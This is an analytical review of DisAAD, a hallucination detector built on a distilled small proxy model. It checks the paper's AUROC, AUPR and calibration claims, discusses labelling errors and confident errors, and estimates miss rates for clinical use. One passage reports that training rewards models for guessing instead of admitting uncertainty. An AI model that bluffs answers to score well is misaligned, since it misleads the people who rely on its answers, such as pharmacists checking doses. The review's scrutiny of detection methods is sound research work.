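The 18.2% average AUROC improvement claimed in the paper's introduction is a relative increase over the strongest rivals on GPT-4. The best rival on average was EigV, which estimates how many distinct groups the target's sampled answers form. EigV averaged 0.620 and DisAAD averaged 0.732, a difference of 11.3 points. DisAAD's 6.7% improvement over the logit score on LLaMA2-70B, reported elsewhere in the paper, is in points.

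The 22.9% gain in AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, also claimed in the introduction, looks unreliable. AUPR depends on the share of answers that count as positive. On BioASQ with GPT-4, a rival method, length-normalised entropy, has an AUROC of 0.609 and an AUPR of 0.483, which is possible only if at most about half the answers are positive. DisAAD's AUROC of 0.699 and AUPR of 0.874 require at least 62% to be positive. The two detectors were almost certainly tested on different answers, or the researchers swapped the positive class for one of them. The AUROC comparison might be affected if the answers differed, but not if the classes were swapped.

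The logit-score baseline also seems weaker than it should be. In the main results, its AUROC on BioASQ is 0.590 when computed from LLaMA2-70B's own logits. A later ablation reports the same value for a version that uses only the single most uncertain token, but 0.632 to 0.637 for versions that use 5 to 25 tokens. At equal token counts in that range, DisAAD leads by 5 to 8 points instead of 11.5. The ablation also lists the same AUROC for DisAAD with one token and with all 128, which may be a copying error.

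The sampling methods were also at a disadvantage because Cui and colleagues drew their ten answers at a temperature of 0.5, which turns a 60/40 split between two tokens into 69/31. Methods that look for disagreement therefore had less to find. None of this erases DisAAD's lead, but the true margin is probably smaller than reported.

### The same small model before distillation

The paper's most informative comparison is on TruthfulQA, where Cui and colleagues scored the same answers with the distilled proxy and with the base proxy, in this case the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

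| Target | AUROC, base proxy | AUROC, distilled proxy | ECE, base proxy | ECE, distilled proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 0.780 | 0.802 | 0.0779 | 0.0741 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.723 | 0.748 | 0.0749 | 0.0664 |
| GPT-4 | 0.778 | 0.808 | 0.0636 | 0.0685 |

Guessing scores 0.5, so with GPT-4 as the target, the base proxy is 0.278 above chance and the distilled proxy is 0.308 above. About 90% of the distilled proxy's advantage over chance was therefore present before distillation. The share is also 90% for Qwen3-32B, and it is 93% for LLaMA2-70B. The base proxy also beats every competing text-only method on this benchmark by a wide margin. With GPT-4 as the target, DisAAD leads EigV by 14.7 points, and the base proxy, a small model that anyone can download, leads it by 11.7.

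The gain from distillation is between two and three points, which is small enough to need a significance test, but the paper doesn't report one. If the researchers used 800 questions, the standard error of each AUROC is about 1.6 points. Both proxies scored the same answers, so the error on the difference should be smaller. The gain appears for all three targets, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

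The overlap between training prompts and test questions could also contribute to the gain. If 33 to 50 of the 800 test questions were also training prompts, 8% to 12% of the pairs used to compute the AUROC would include at least one of them. Ordering all those pairs correctly would add 1.8 to 2.7 points, nearly the whole gain. That is an extreme case, because the proxy never sees which answers are correct. But ruling out a smaller effect would require a test set that excludes the training prompts.

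Changing the size of the proxy matters about as much as distilling it. With LLaMA2-70B as the target, the distilled proxies with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters scored 0.777 and 0.780, neither better than the base 3-billion model. Cui and colleagues suggest that the largest proxy is overconfident, as larger LLMs tend to be, but its calibration error (0.072) was slightly lower than that of the 3-billion version (0.074). They don't report base results for the 1-billion and 8-billion models, so the effect of distillation on them is unknown.

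The calibration results give no clearer support. The paper reports that distillation improved calibration for Qwen3-32B and GPT-4, but its figures show calibration getting worse for GPT-4. The changes are all below 0.01. The researchers must have converted the uncertainty score into a probability to compute ECE, but they don't explain how, so a hospital couldn't reproduce these values or use them to set a threshold.

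The paper has no base-proxy results for BioASQ or TriviaQA. Distillation might help more, help less or do harm on BioASQ, which is the closest of the three benchmarks to a pharmacist's questions. TruthfulQA is also the only one of the three for which the researchers judged correctness by BLEURT, a text-similarity measure. In earlier work on the logit score, BLEURT produced much higher scores than a model judge did.

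### What a perfect copy would score

Distillation aims to produce a proxy whose answers are indistinguishable from the target's. If it succeeded completely, the proxy would write each word with the target's probabilities, and its entropy would be about the same as the target's. The entropies would still differ slightly at each position because the models divide text into different tokens. For the two open targets, the paper includes the numbers needed to judge how well such a proxy would detect hallucinations.

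| Target | Benchmark | AUROC of the target's own entropy | AUROC of the distilled proxy's entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | TruthfulQA | 0.673 | 0.753 |
| LLaMA2-70B | BioASQ | 0.597 | 0.676 |
| LLaMA2-70B | TriviaQA | 0.593 | 0.581 |
| Qwen3-32B | TruthfulQA | 0.659 | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-32B | BioASQ | 0.647 | 0.687 |
| Qwen3-32B | TriviaQA | 0.666 | 0.713 |

In five of six cases, the proxy's entropy predicts the target's errors better than the target's own entropy does. This couldn't happen if the proxy only relayed the target's uncertainty, so its entropy must reflect something else, such as the difficulty of the question or the wording of the answer.

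The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the paper seems to average the target's entropy over all tokens and doesn't report how many tokens it used for the proxy. On BioASQ with LLaMA2-70B, though, the best token count raises the target's figure only from 0.597 to 0.605. Entropy is also only one measure of a model's uncertainty, and hidden states may contain much more information.

Cui and colleagues report that DisAAD often outperforms methods that read the target model directly. They explain that those methods inherit flawed signals from the target, while the small proxy "appears to provide a more reliable result". Any small model with different flaws might outperform them too.

 

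The explanation implies that the proxy is useful as a second opinion because it differs from the target. If distillation made the proxy a perfect copy of LLaMA2-70B, the entropy AUROC on TruthfulQA would fall from 0.753 to about 0.673. DisAAD's short training leaves the proxy far from a perfect copy. Its modest gain may come from adapting the proxy to the target's phrasing, so that less of the proxy's uncertainty concerns style and more concerns facts, though no experiment in the paper tests this.

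### When the small model's doubt helps

Whatever the source of the proxy's doubt, each answer falls into one of four cases.

| | Proxy sure, no flag | Proxy unsure, flag |
|---|---|---|
| **Target right** | The correct answer passes | False alarm |
| **Target wrong** | Miss | The software catches the hallucination |

The detector works when the bottom-right case is common and the top-right case is rare. If the target wrongly gives a daily dose for methotrexate and the small model is uncertain about the drug, the pharmacist sees a flag. The flag can appear even if the target would repeat the error in every sample, so a small model with different gaps can catch mistakes that semantic entropy misses.

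Misses can arise in two ways. The proxy may assign high probability to the same wrong answer as the target, perhaps because both models were trained on the same mistaken web pages or because the proxy learned the error from the distillation set. Or the proxy may assign high probability to the correct word, "week". DisAAD's score doesn't depend on which word the target wrote, so it can stay low even when the target wrote "day".

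*Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) measured how much several models' errors overlap on multiple-choice questions from 12 datasets. The correlation between GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B in which questions they answered correctly was 0.39. Between GPT-4 and the smaller Llama 2 13B, it was 0.19. GPT-4 answered 73.5% of questions correctly and Llama 2 70B 58.8%. If these figures describe the same pool of questions, they imply roughly the following split per 100 questions.

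| | Llama 2 70B right | Llama 2 70B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4 right** | 52 | 22 |
| **GPT-4 wrong** | 7 | 19 |

Llama 2 70B fails on 73% of the questions that GPT-4 gets wrong and on 30% of those GPT-4 gets right. A detector that flagged GPT-4 whenever Llama was wrong would have an AUROC of about 0.72. The same calculation gives 0.61 for the 13-billion-parameter model, which was right 47.2% of the time. A detector that used the proxy's graded confidence could exceed these figures, because confidence can carry more information than whether an answer was right or wrong. The figures show that a proxy can be a useful but imperfect detector without special access to the target, as long as it tends to get the same questions wrong.

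On the 19 shared failures, Llama gives a warning if its uncertainty is high, but not if it confidently picks the same wrong option as the other model. Correlation in correctness can't separate these cases, because it doesn't record which wrong answers the models chose.

### A surrogate without distillation

Shrivastava and colleagues also tested the simplest kind of proxy. They scored GPT-4's answer using the probability that Llama 2 70B gave to its own answer to the same question. They did not train Llama for this task or show it GPT-4's answer, so the score, by design, measures Llama's confidence in its own answer.

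The main measure was accuracy after skipping the least certain questions, averaged over every possible share of skipped questions. For GPT-4's answers, random skipping gave 73.5%, skipping by GPT-4's stated confidence gave 80.5%, and skipping by the probability from Llama, the surrogate, gave 82.1%. The surrogate did better than stated confidence on 9 of the 12 datasets. By AUROC, however, the two were almost level, at 0.657 for the surrogate and 0.650 for stated confidence.

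One of the three losses was on TruthfulQA, where the surrogate's AUROC was only about 0.54. DisAAD's base proxy reached 0.778 on the same benchmark, with another version of GPT-4 as the target, but the tasks differ a good deal. DisAAD's proxy reads a free-text answer, so its output can depend on what the target wrote, including the answer's length and hedging, while the surrogate only answers a multiple-choice question. Cui and colleagues don't report results for a detector that only counts words, which would be a useful control for DisAAD.

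The surrogate also worked less well on more accurate targets. Its AUROC fell from 0.708 for GPT-3.5 to 0.671 for Claude-v1.3 and 0.657 for GPT-4. A pharmacy in 2026 would use a target much stronger than GPT-4, and a small model may be unsure about many answers that such a target gets right. In this test, Llama's probabilities predicted its own correctness better than that of the other models, with an AUROC of 0.738, which is the opposite of the pattern in DisAAD's entropy results. The difference may come from the question format.

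Calibration suffered more than ranking. The surrogate's average calibration error for GPT-4 was 0.242, compared with 0.164 for stated confidence. When Llama judged its own answers, the error was 0.148. This difference would be expected if the surrogate's probabilities reflect Llama's uncertainty, since a probability of 60% may be about right for Llama on a given question but far too low for GPT-4.

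The best argument for proxies in this work is that they add information to other confidence signals. GPT-4 stated a confidence of 0.9 on half the questions, so its scores could not rank those answers. Using Llama's probability only to break such ties raised the AUROC from 0.650 to 0.692. A weighted mix of the two reached 0.699 and also reduced the calibration error to 0.123. Adding the proxy to a more expensive method that samples GPT-4's confidence several times raised that method's AUROC from 0.719 to 0.741. Some current models state their confidence much more accurately than GPT-4 did in 2023, so the gain today may be smaller.

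### Proxies that read the evidence

Other detectors do not try to measure the target's uncertainty. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026), a small model reads a source document, a question and an answer. A classifier then uses the small model's internal activity, especially its attention to the source, to estimate whether the answer departs from the source. The small model is not trained on the target's answers, but the classifier is trained on 72,135 labelled examples.

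Seven readers with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters all had AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.84 on RAGTruth, a set of labelled answers from six LLMs. As in DisAAD's tests, a 3-billion-parameter Llama did slightly better than an 8-billion-parameter one. The AUROCs may be similar partly because all seven systems share some inputs, such as the score of an existing hallucination detector, although attention to the source had most of the weight in one part of the classifier.

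The AUROC varied little with which LLM wrote the answer. With the largest reader, it was 0.85 for GPT-4's answers and between 0.81 and 0.84 for those of the other five. This is good evidence that a proxy can be useful without imitating another model. The reader compares two texts, so it doesn't need the right dose in its training data, but the pharmacy would have to supply the drug's official label along with each question.

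The seven systems performed worse on LLM-AggreFact, a collection that Singh and colleagues kept out of training. The systems' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on true and false claims) was 67% to 70%, while MiniCheck-FT5, a model built for checking claims against documents, reached 75%. The researchers attribute the drop to the length of the sources, which averaged about 3,000 characters in LLM-AggreFact. They had cut the training sources to 1,200 characters.

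The same mismatch between proxy and target arises in detecting LLM-written text. In *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence*, Chen and Khisti (2026) use an ordinary GPT-2 model to judge whether a person or an LLM wrote a passage. They warn that a mismatch between the proxy and the unknown source makes calibration drift worse. Their detector therefore relies on how the proxy's surprisal rises and falls from word to word, and compares this pattern with reference texts from people and machines. Because the detector tests authorship rather than truth, its success is not direct evidence about hallucinations. But it does show that a small model's probabilities respond to style, which a hallucination score would ideally ignore.

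### What the target's own states contain

Tests on open models suggest how much a proxy leaves out. *Reasoning Denoiser* (Fang, Nguyen-Thanh et al., 2026) studied models that write out long reasoning before they answer. On TruthfulQA with Qwen3-8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.544. SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with other samples from the same model, had 0.531, and perplexity, computed from the model's token probabilities, had 0.582. A classifier trained on the model's hidden states and labelled answers had 0.804. Removing irrelevant and repetitive reasoning steps raised this to 0.864.

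Sampling also scores low in DisAAD's tests. TruthfulQA contains many questions on which models consistently repeat a popular falsehood, which makes it hard for semantic entropy and favours any method that uses a second model to read the answers. DisAAD's largest leads over text-only methods are also on TruthfulQA. On BioASQ with GPT-4, it leads semantic entropy by only four points.

The hidden-state result is harder to apply, because the classifier had labels and DisAAD's proxy doesn't. Still, information about the target's errors seems to be mostly in its hidden states and only faintly in its word choices. A proxy learns from the words, so even careful distillation would pass on little of that information.

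Proxies are clearly faster to run. Semantic entropy took Fang and colleagues 1,141 seconds on a test set of about 200 questions, or more than five seconds per question, and SelfCheckGPT took nearly twice as long. A small model needs only one pass over an existing answer. For a hospital with thousands of queries a day, a slightly weaker detector that runs on every answer may be more useful than a better one that runs on a few.

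### Experiments that would settle the question

Cui and colleagues trained proxies for three targets, so they already have most of what they need for a direct test: scoring each target's answers with every proxy. For example, they could use the proxy for Qwen3-32B to score GPT-4's answers. If each proxy did best on its own target, distillation would have transferred something specific to that target. If the proxies were interchangeable, the gain would come from general practice at answering questions or from the style that chatbots share.

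The paper also has no run without the discriminator. Its distilled proxy differs from the base proxy in both the discriminator and ordinary training on the target's answers, so the gain could come entirely from the ordinary training. This omission is serious because the discriminator's loss may not reach the proxy's weights at all. Setting the loss weight $\lambda$ to zero would provide the missing run without new data.

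The researchers also did not vary the share of false answers in the distillation set, the selection rule or the mix of topics. Every test used a benchmark that had supplied half the training prompts. Distilling a proxy on trivia and testing it on drug questions would give a better idea of how it performs when a pharmacist asks about something new. Until someone runs such a test, it is safest to assume that the distilled proxy behaves much like the original small model on unfamiliar questions.

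## How many hallucinations get past a given benchmark score

A hospital can't tell from an AUROC alone how many wrong doses will reach the pharmacist unflagged. That depends on the threshold, and Cui and colleagues don't report a miss rate at any threshold. Estimating one from an AUROC requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed.

### From AUROC to misses

A common assumption is that the scores of correct and wrong answers follow two bell curves (normal distributions) of equal spread, with the wrong answers centred higher. Let $d$ be the distance between the centres in standard deviations, and $\Phi(x)$ the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The difference between a random wrong answer's score and a random correct one's then has a mean of $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, so

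$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

Unless a named study measured them, the catch rates in this section, including the figures below, are calculated by assuming that the scores of correct answers and hallucinations are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. A threshold that flags 10% of correct answers then lies 1.28 standard deviations above their mean. The share of hallucinations it catches is $1-\Phi(1.28-d)$, where $d$ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. An AUROC of 0.70 gives a $d$ of 0.74 and a catch rate of 29%.

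| AUROC | Hallucinations caught if 10% of correct answers are flagged | Correct answers flagged if 95% of hallucinations are caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 18% | 90% |
| 0.70 | 29% | 82% |
| 0.80 | 46% | 68% |
| 0.90 | 70% | 43% |

DisAAD's average of 0.73 with GPT-4 as the target corresponds to a catch rate of 34%.

Suppose the pharmacy's target model gives 10,000 answers and 500 are wrong. With an AUROC of 0.70 and a 10% false alarm rate, the software flags 950 correct answers and 147 wrong ones, and misses 353. Of the 8,903 unflagged answers, 4.0% are wrong, compared with 5% of all answers, so the pharmacist learns very little from a missing flag. With an AUROC of 0.80 and the same false alarm rate, the software misses 268, and 3.0% of unflagged answers are wrong. Catching 475 of the 500 at this higher AUROC would also mean flagging about 6,400 correct answers, so many that the pharmacist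 could reasonably check every answer instead.

The flags are less useful when the target model is more accurate. If only 100 of the 10,000 answers are wrong and the AUROC is still 0.70, about 97% of flags are false alarms, and staff will probably stop reading them.

Real scores needn't follow bell curves, and the same AUROC can hide quite different detectors. All three cases below have an AUROC of 0.80.

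| How the wrong answers score | Caught at 10% false alarms | Correct answers flagged to catch 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, as above | 46% | 68% |
| 60% score above every correct answer, 40% score like correct answers | 64% | 88% |
| Spread evenly among the top-scoring 40% of correct answers | 25% | 38% |

So the bell-curve figures could be off by about 20 points in either direction. A hospital would need to know the miss rate at its own threshold, which Cui and colleagues could compute from scores they already have.

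### When every score is too low

Most of the faults in the training answers and the discriminator should make the proxy's scores too low. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.80, and the hospital sets the threshold so that it flags 10% of correct answers. The developers later retrain the proxy, and every score falls by half a standard deviation, but the hospital keeps its old threshold. The detector then catches 28% of wrong answers instead of 46%, so it misses 361 of the 500 instead of 268.

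The AUROC is still 0.80, and no other ranking measure would show the drop either. The hospital might welcome the change at first, since false alarms fall from 950 to about 355.

If only the wrong answers' scores fall by half a standard deviation, the catch rate is again 28%, but the AUROC drops to 0.69. A proxy that learns the target's false statements as facts could cause this shift in scores. AUROC is therefore useful for finding faults that affect wrong answers more than correct ones, if the test set contains the affected questions.

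Calibration error depends on the values of the scores, so in principle it can reveal a uniform drop, but only if the researchers convert scores into probabilities the same way before and after the drop. Refitting the conversion to each new set of scores removes the shift, so the calibration error stays low even though the hospital's threshold is wrong.

A useless detector can also have a low calibration error. If 5% of the target's answers are wrong and the detector gives every answer a 0% chance of being wrong, its ECE is 0.05, but it never flags anything. DisAAD's ECE with GPT-4 on TruthfulQA was 0.0685. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the error rates differ, but an ECE of that size doesn't guarantee that a detector will catch hallucinations. ECE also counts overconfidence and underconfidence in the answers equally, although overconfidence leads to misses and underconfidence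 leads to false alarms.

Averaging also hides calibration errors on small groups of answers. Suppose the detector gives all 10,000 answers a 95% chance of being right, and 9,500 are right. Its ECE is zero. If 200 of those answers concern drugs taken weekly and only 120 of the 200 are right, the detector is overconfident by 35 percentage points on that group. The ECE is still zero because the other 9,800 answers are 95.7% accurate, which brings the overall accuracy to 95%.

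### Who decides which answers are wrong

Researchers must label each answer as right or wrong before computing an AUROC, and for free text they usually use software to do this. Cui and colleagues label TruthfulQA answers with the similarity measure BLEURT, using a cut-off of 0.5. For BioASQ and TriviaQA, they use a language model that compares each answer with the accepted ones and returns 1 or 0.

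Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out what labelling errors do to an AUROC. If the errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores, their formula simplifies to

$$\text{measured AUROC}=0.5+(\text{true AUROC}-0.5)(a+b-1)$$

where $a$ is the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and $b$ is the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. With $a=0.9$ and $b=0.8$, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.71. Random errors like these make every detector look worse than it is, but on average they don't change which detector comes out ahead.

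Label errors do more damage when the detector shares them. Suppose that half of 1,000 answers are correct, and that half of the correct answers and half of the incorrect ones are long. A detector that gives long answers a higher score is no better than guessing. But if the labelling software wrongly rejects 40% of the long correct answers because the extra words reduce their similarity to a short reference, the detector's measured AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.60, even though it still cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

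Santilli and colleagues found this effect in practice. They tested eight uncertainty measures on four datasets and four models, and labelled the answers in seven ways. Plain answer length did about as well as real detectors when the labels were based on word overlap or embeddings, but it came last when they came from a language-model judge. Four people also rated each of 450 answers, and the language-model judges' labels matched their ratings best. Labels based on similarity depended heavily on the cut-off, and the best cut-off differed between tasks. Some commonly used cut-offs gave labels that had no agreement with the human ratings.

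*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares two ways of labelling the same answers, one by word overlap (ROUGE) and one by GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The answers came from an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral on three question sets. Perplexity had the largest drop in AUROC, from 0.852 with ROUGE labels to 0.584 with the judge's, for Mistral on one question set. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but that figure divides by the lower score, and relative to the higher score the drop is 31%. The catch rate at 10% false alarms falls further than either percentage, from 58% to 16%.

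The effect was much weaker for Llama. Averaged over the three sets, perplexity rose from 0.715 to 0.725 and semantic entropy from 0.751 to 0.760, so the judge's labels made both look slightly better. Poor labels can therefore distort a score in either direction, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct DisAAD's results.

In *The Illusion of Progress*, the judge also agreed with humans more than ROUGE did, with an agreement score of 0.72 compared with 0.14. But the researchers chose the 200 answers to include many on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so ROUGE would probably score higher on a random sample.

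The two studies disagree about how well answer length predicts errors. In *The Illusion of Progress*, length remains a good predictor even with the judge's labels. The number of tokens in a single Mistral answer had an average AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.635 for perplexity and 0.732 for semantic entropy. Wrong answers in that study did tend to be longer. Santilli and colleagues used different models, prompts and judges, any of which could explain the difference. A detector can therefore benefit from a real link between length and errors on one dataset and lose that advantage on another.

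Neither study tested BLEURT. The most similar metric that both tested is BERTScore, which also relies on a pretrained BERT model. *The Illusion of Progress* found that BERTScore matched the judge's labels less well than ROUGE did. The most direct evidence comes from Ma and colleagues. When they replaced BLEURT with a model judge, the logit score performed worse on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, a drop equivalent to its catch rate falling from 46% to 20%.

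DisAAD's score may depend on answer length because it averages the most uncertain 20% of an answer's tokens, which is one token in a five-token answer and 20 in a 100-token answer. If every token's uncertainty is an independent draw from the same normal distribution, the expected score is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean for five tokens and approaches 1.40 as answers get longer. Longer answers would then get somewhat higher scores even though their tokens are no more uncertain on average. If BLEURT also rejects long correct answers more often than short ones, the AUROC on TruthfulQA is inflated. It is an open question whether BLEURT does this at a cut-off of 0.5, and having people label a few hundred answers would settle it.

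The model judge is instructed to score an answer 1 if it matches an accepted answer and 0 otherwise, so "I don't know" counts as wrong. But a pharmacist can recognize a refusal without the software's help. If 100 of the 500 wrong answers were refusals and the software caught all of them, an overall catch rate of 46% would mean it caught only about 33% of the other 400.

Cui and colleagues also give GPT-4, one of their target models, as an example of a judge. Santilli and colleagues warn that a detector can look too good if the same model is used for both detection and judging, although they expect the effect to be small because judges make few errors. DisAAD's proxy learns from GPT-4's answers, so it could also pick up any bias toward certain wording that GPT-4 has as a judge.

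### How current detectors perform

Comparisons between detectors are much more informative when every detector is tested on the same questions and labels. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets, which included summaries, code and tool use as well as question answering. The four main models were Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers, and the researchers left out refusals. None of the 16 detectors is a distilled proxy, so the benchmark covers DisAAD's competitors but doesn't show where DisAAD would rank among them.

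Detectors that need only text had average scores between 0.606 and 0.676, depending on the model. That corresponds to catching 18% to 26% of hallucinations at a 10% false-alarm rate. For Llama-3.1-8B, the next table compares the average of the text-only detectors with SAPLMA, a classifier trained on the model's hidden states and labelled answers.

| Task | Text-only average | Caught | SAPLMA | Caught |
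|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.702 | 30% | 0.810 | 48% |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.656 | 24% | 0.780 | 42% |
| Summaries | 0.596 | 17% | 0.666 | 25% |
| Mathematics | 0.739 | 35% | 0.833 | 53% |
| Code | 0.611 | 19% | 0.712 | 31% |

Even with access to hidden states and labels, SAPLMA misses about half the errors in question answering and three quarters of those in summaries. The miss rate on summaries is worrying for a hospital that uses an LLM to summarise patient notes.

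Access to the model's internals doesn't guarantee a good detector. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the detectors that read hidden states averaged 0.659 and the text-only ones 0.661. Some hidden-state methods performed close to chance, which pulled their average down. Semantic entropy did much worse than in Farquhar and colleagues' original tests, with an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.66 on question answering. Li and colleagues gave it five samples instead of ten, which may account for some of the gap.

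Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) are more pessimistic. In *PARALLAX*, they argue that flaws in how the popular benchmarks were built explain much of the reported progress. A simple text-similarity baseline with no access to the model's internals got nearly perfect scores by exploiting those flaws. They tested 22 methods on 12 open models and six collections of text under controlled conditions, and most of the established methods performed close to chance. The consistent exceptions were SAPLMA and their own DRIFT, which both learn from labelled examples and from hidden states, which a closed model doesn't expose.

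Hidden states don't always outperform token probabilities. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested seven open models on 500 TriviaQA questions each. In the five largest, with 410 million to 7 billion parameters, the average probability of the answer's tokens separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs between 0.711 and 0.761, better than a classifier on hidden states. The classifier used only the first few positions of each answer and had few training examples, which may explain why it did worse than SAPLMA does elsewhere. The result is mildly encouraging for DisAAD, because its proxy also uses output scores.

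DisAAD trains without labels of right and wrong, which some theory suggests is a serious handicap. According to *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), detecting hallucinations after learning only from correct examples is equivalent to identifying a language from samples of it, a classic problem known to be very hard. Adding examples labelled as wrong makes reliable detection possible. The theorem uses a strict standard, in which the detector must eventually decide with certainty whether a model hallucinates at all, so it doesn't rule out a useful AUROC without labels. But it fits the pattern in *PARALLAX*.

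### Errors made with confidence

An uncertainty score can detect only the errors a model is uncertain about. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) shows that models also hallucinate with high certainty, even on questions where tests show they have the correct knowledge. The paper finds such errors consistently across models and datasets, and reports that existing mitigation methods work poorly on them.

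*HACK* (2025) sorts hallucinations by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and how certain it is. A target model might wrongly give a daily dose for methotrexate because it never learned the right dose, or despite having learned it. In either case it can be certain or uncertain. A proxy that perfectly copied the target's uncertainty would help detect only the uncertain cases.

Training may add to the problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers reward models for guessing. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and zero otherwise, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A model tuned to do well on such tests learns to answer when it should say it doesn't know.

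*Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (Joo, Min and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough estimate of how common confident errors are in an old model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The model answered about 2,000 questions, then answered them again with the answer already begun by a phrase such as "It must be" or "I am not sure but it could be". Depending on the phrase and the question set, 33% to 48% of the wrong answers stayed the same, as did 83% to 90% of the correct ones. A detector that flagged changed answers would miss a third to a half of the errors and wrongly flag 10% to 17% of the correct answers. Few papers report measured miss rates like these. But current models may behave differently, and a model may be unsure of an answer even if it stays the same after one change of wording.

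Confident errors limit any detector that relies on the target's uncertainty. Suppose a share $c$ of hallucinations are confident errors that score just like correct answers, and the detector ranks all other hallucinations above every correct answer. Its AUROC is then $1-c/2$, and at a 10% false-alarm rate it catches $1-0.9c$ of the hallucinations. These limits are 0.83 and 70% if $c$ is one third, and 0.75 and 55% if $c$ is one half. Lowering the threshold enough to catch half of the confident errors would also flag half of the correct answers.

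Cui and colleagues say that DisAAD can recognise overconfidence from low aleatoric uncertainty (AU) combined with high epistemic uncertainty (EU). In their illustration, the proxy shows this pattern for the wrong answer "France" and low values of both for the correct answer "America". If both words answer the same question after the same preceding text, the formulas can't produce that difference, because they don't depend on which word the target wrote.

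The product of AU and EU is also small whenever AU is small. For example, a confident error with an AU of 0.05 and an EU of 0.5 scores 0.025. A harmless answer that could be worded in several ways, with an AU of 1.5 and an EU of 0.05, scores 0.075, so any threshold that catches the error also flags the harmless answer.

High EU isn't a reliable sign of missing knowledge either, because the formula tends to produce it whenever the proxy strongly favors one token. Suppose the score uses the top ten logits. If one of them is 30 and the other nine are zero, AU is zero and EU is $10/(10+30)=0.25$. If all ten are 30, the proxy favors none of the tokens, yet EU is only $10/(10+300)=0.03$. A correct answer that the proxy strongly favors would thus fit Cui and colleagues' definition of "overconfident". Even a perfect measure of missing knowledge would miss the errors Simhi and colleagues describe,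 in which the model has the knowledge but still gets the answer wrong.

DisAAD might still detect hallucinations that the target would repeat every time, because its proxy is an imperfect copy and can be unsure of those answers. The results on TruthfulQA suggest that this happens. With GPT-4 as the target, semantic entropy scored 0.496, no better than guessing, while DisAAD and the untrained base proxy both did far better. However, all of these results depend on BLEURT's labels.

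A direct test would be to count how many wrong answers DisAAD flags when the target gives the same wrong answer in every sample. The data exist, because Cui and colleagues drew ten answers per question from GPT-4 and LLaMA2-70B for the rival methods, but the paper doesn't include this count.

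## Evidence from medicine, law and other high-stakes use

There seems to be no public record of a hospital, law firm or bank using DisAAD or any other detector built on a distilled proxy, and no incident report that blames one for a missed hallucination. Cui and colleagues tested DisAAD only on benchmark questions. The benchmark closest to clinical work was BioASQ, from which they used only factoid questions, which have short factual answers. DisAAD's AUROC there with GPT-4 was 0.70. In their conclusion, they still look forward to "safer and more trustworthy deployment in real-world applications", and in their ethics statement they expect no direct ethical concern.

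The lack of reported failures is weak evidence of safety, because few people, if any, use proxy-based detectors, and a miss is hard to trace afterwards. If a detector misses a wrong dose, the pharmacist sees no flag, and whoever later discovers the error has little reason to look up an uncertainty score. All the evidence below is therefore indirect and comes from other kinds of detectors or from LLMs used without one.

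### How often clinical answers are wrong

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that, in primary care in Africa, evaluators found fabricated or clinically inaccurate content in 50 of the system's 1,469 responses (3.4%). In 14 of these, the system had misidentified a drug or misread an abbreviation. For example, it took "FGC" to mean "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition". In another eight, it misinterpreted a measurement. It called an oxygen saturation of 95% abnormal, for instance, although the patient was in Nairobi, about 1,800 metres above sea level.

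With so few errors, most flags would be false alarms. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, a detector with an AUROC of 0.70 that flags 10% of correct responses would flag 142 correct responses here and catch about 15 of the 50 hallucinations.

Detecting some of these errors also requires local knowledge that a small general-purpose model may lack. If "FGC" was rarely used for a patient's general condition in a Llama model's training data, the model might assign a high probability to the wrong reading.

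### Uncertainty scores on clinical questions

*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) tested uncertainty scores for ten open models on 1,810 exam questions from eleven specialties. The models wrote free-text answers, which software matched to one of four options. Semantic entropy over ten answers did best overall. Most scores that need only one pass through the model did poorly at both ranking and calibration, including the negative log-probability of the model's default answer, which had done well on non-clinical questions in earlier work. DisAAD also needs only one pass, but through a second model, so it may not have the same weakness.

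Semantic entropy worked best at separating a model's own right and wrong answers for the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, which matches DisAAD's main proxy in size and family. It beat the second-best model, which has 32 billion parameters, by a statistically significant margin. This is encouraging for small proxies, but the test required ten samples and covered the model's own errors, not those of a larger target. Llama-3.2-3B was also among the worst calibrated models.

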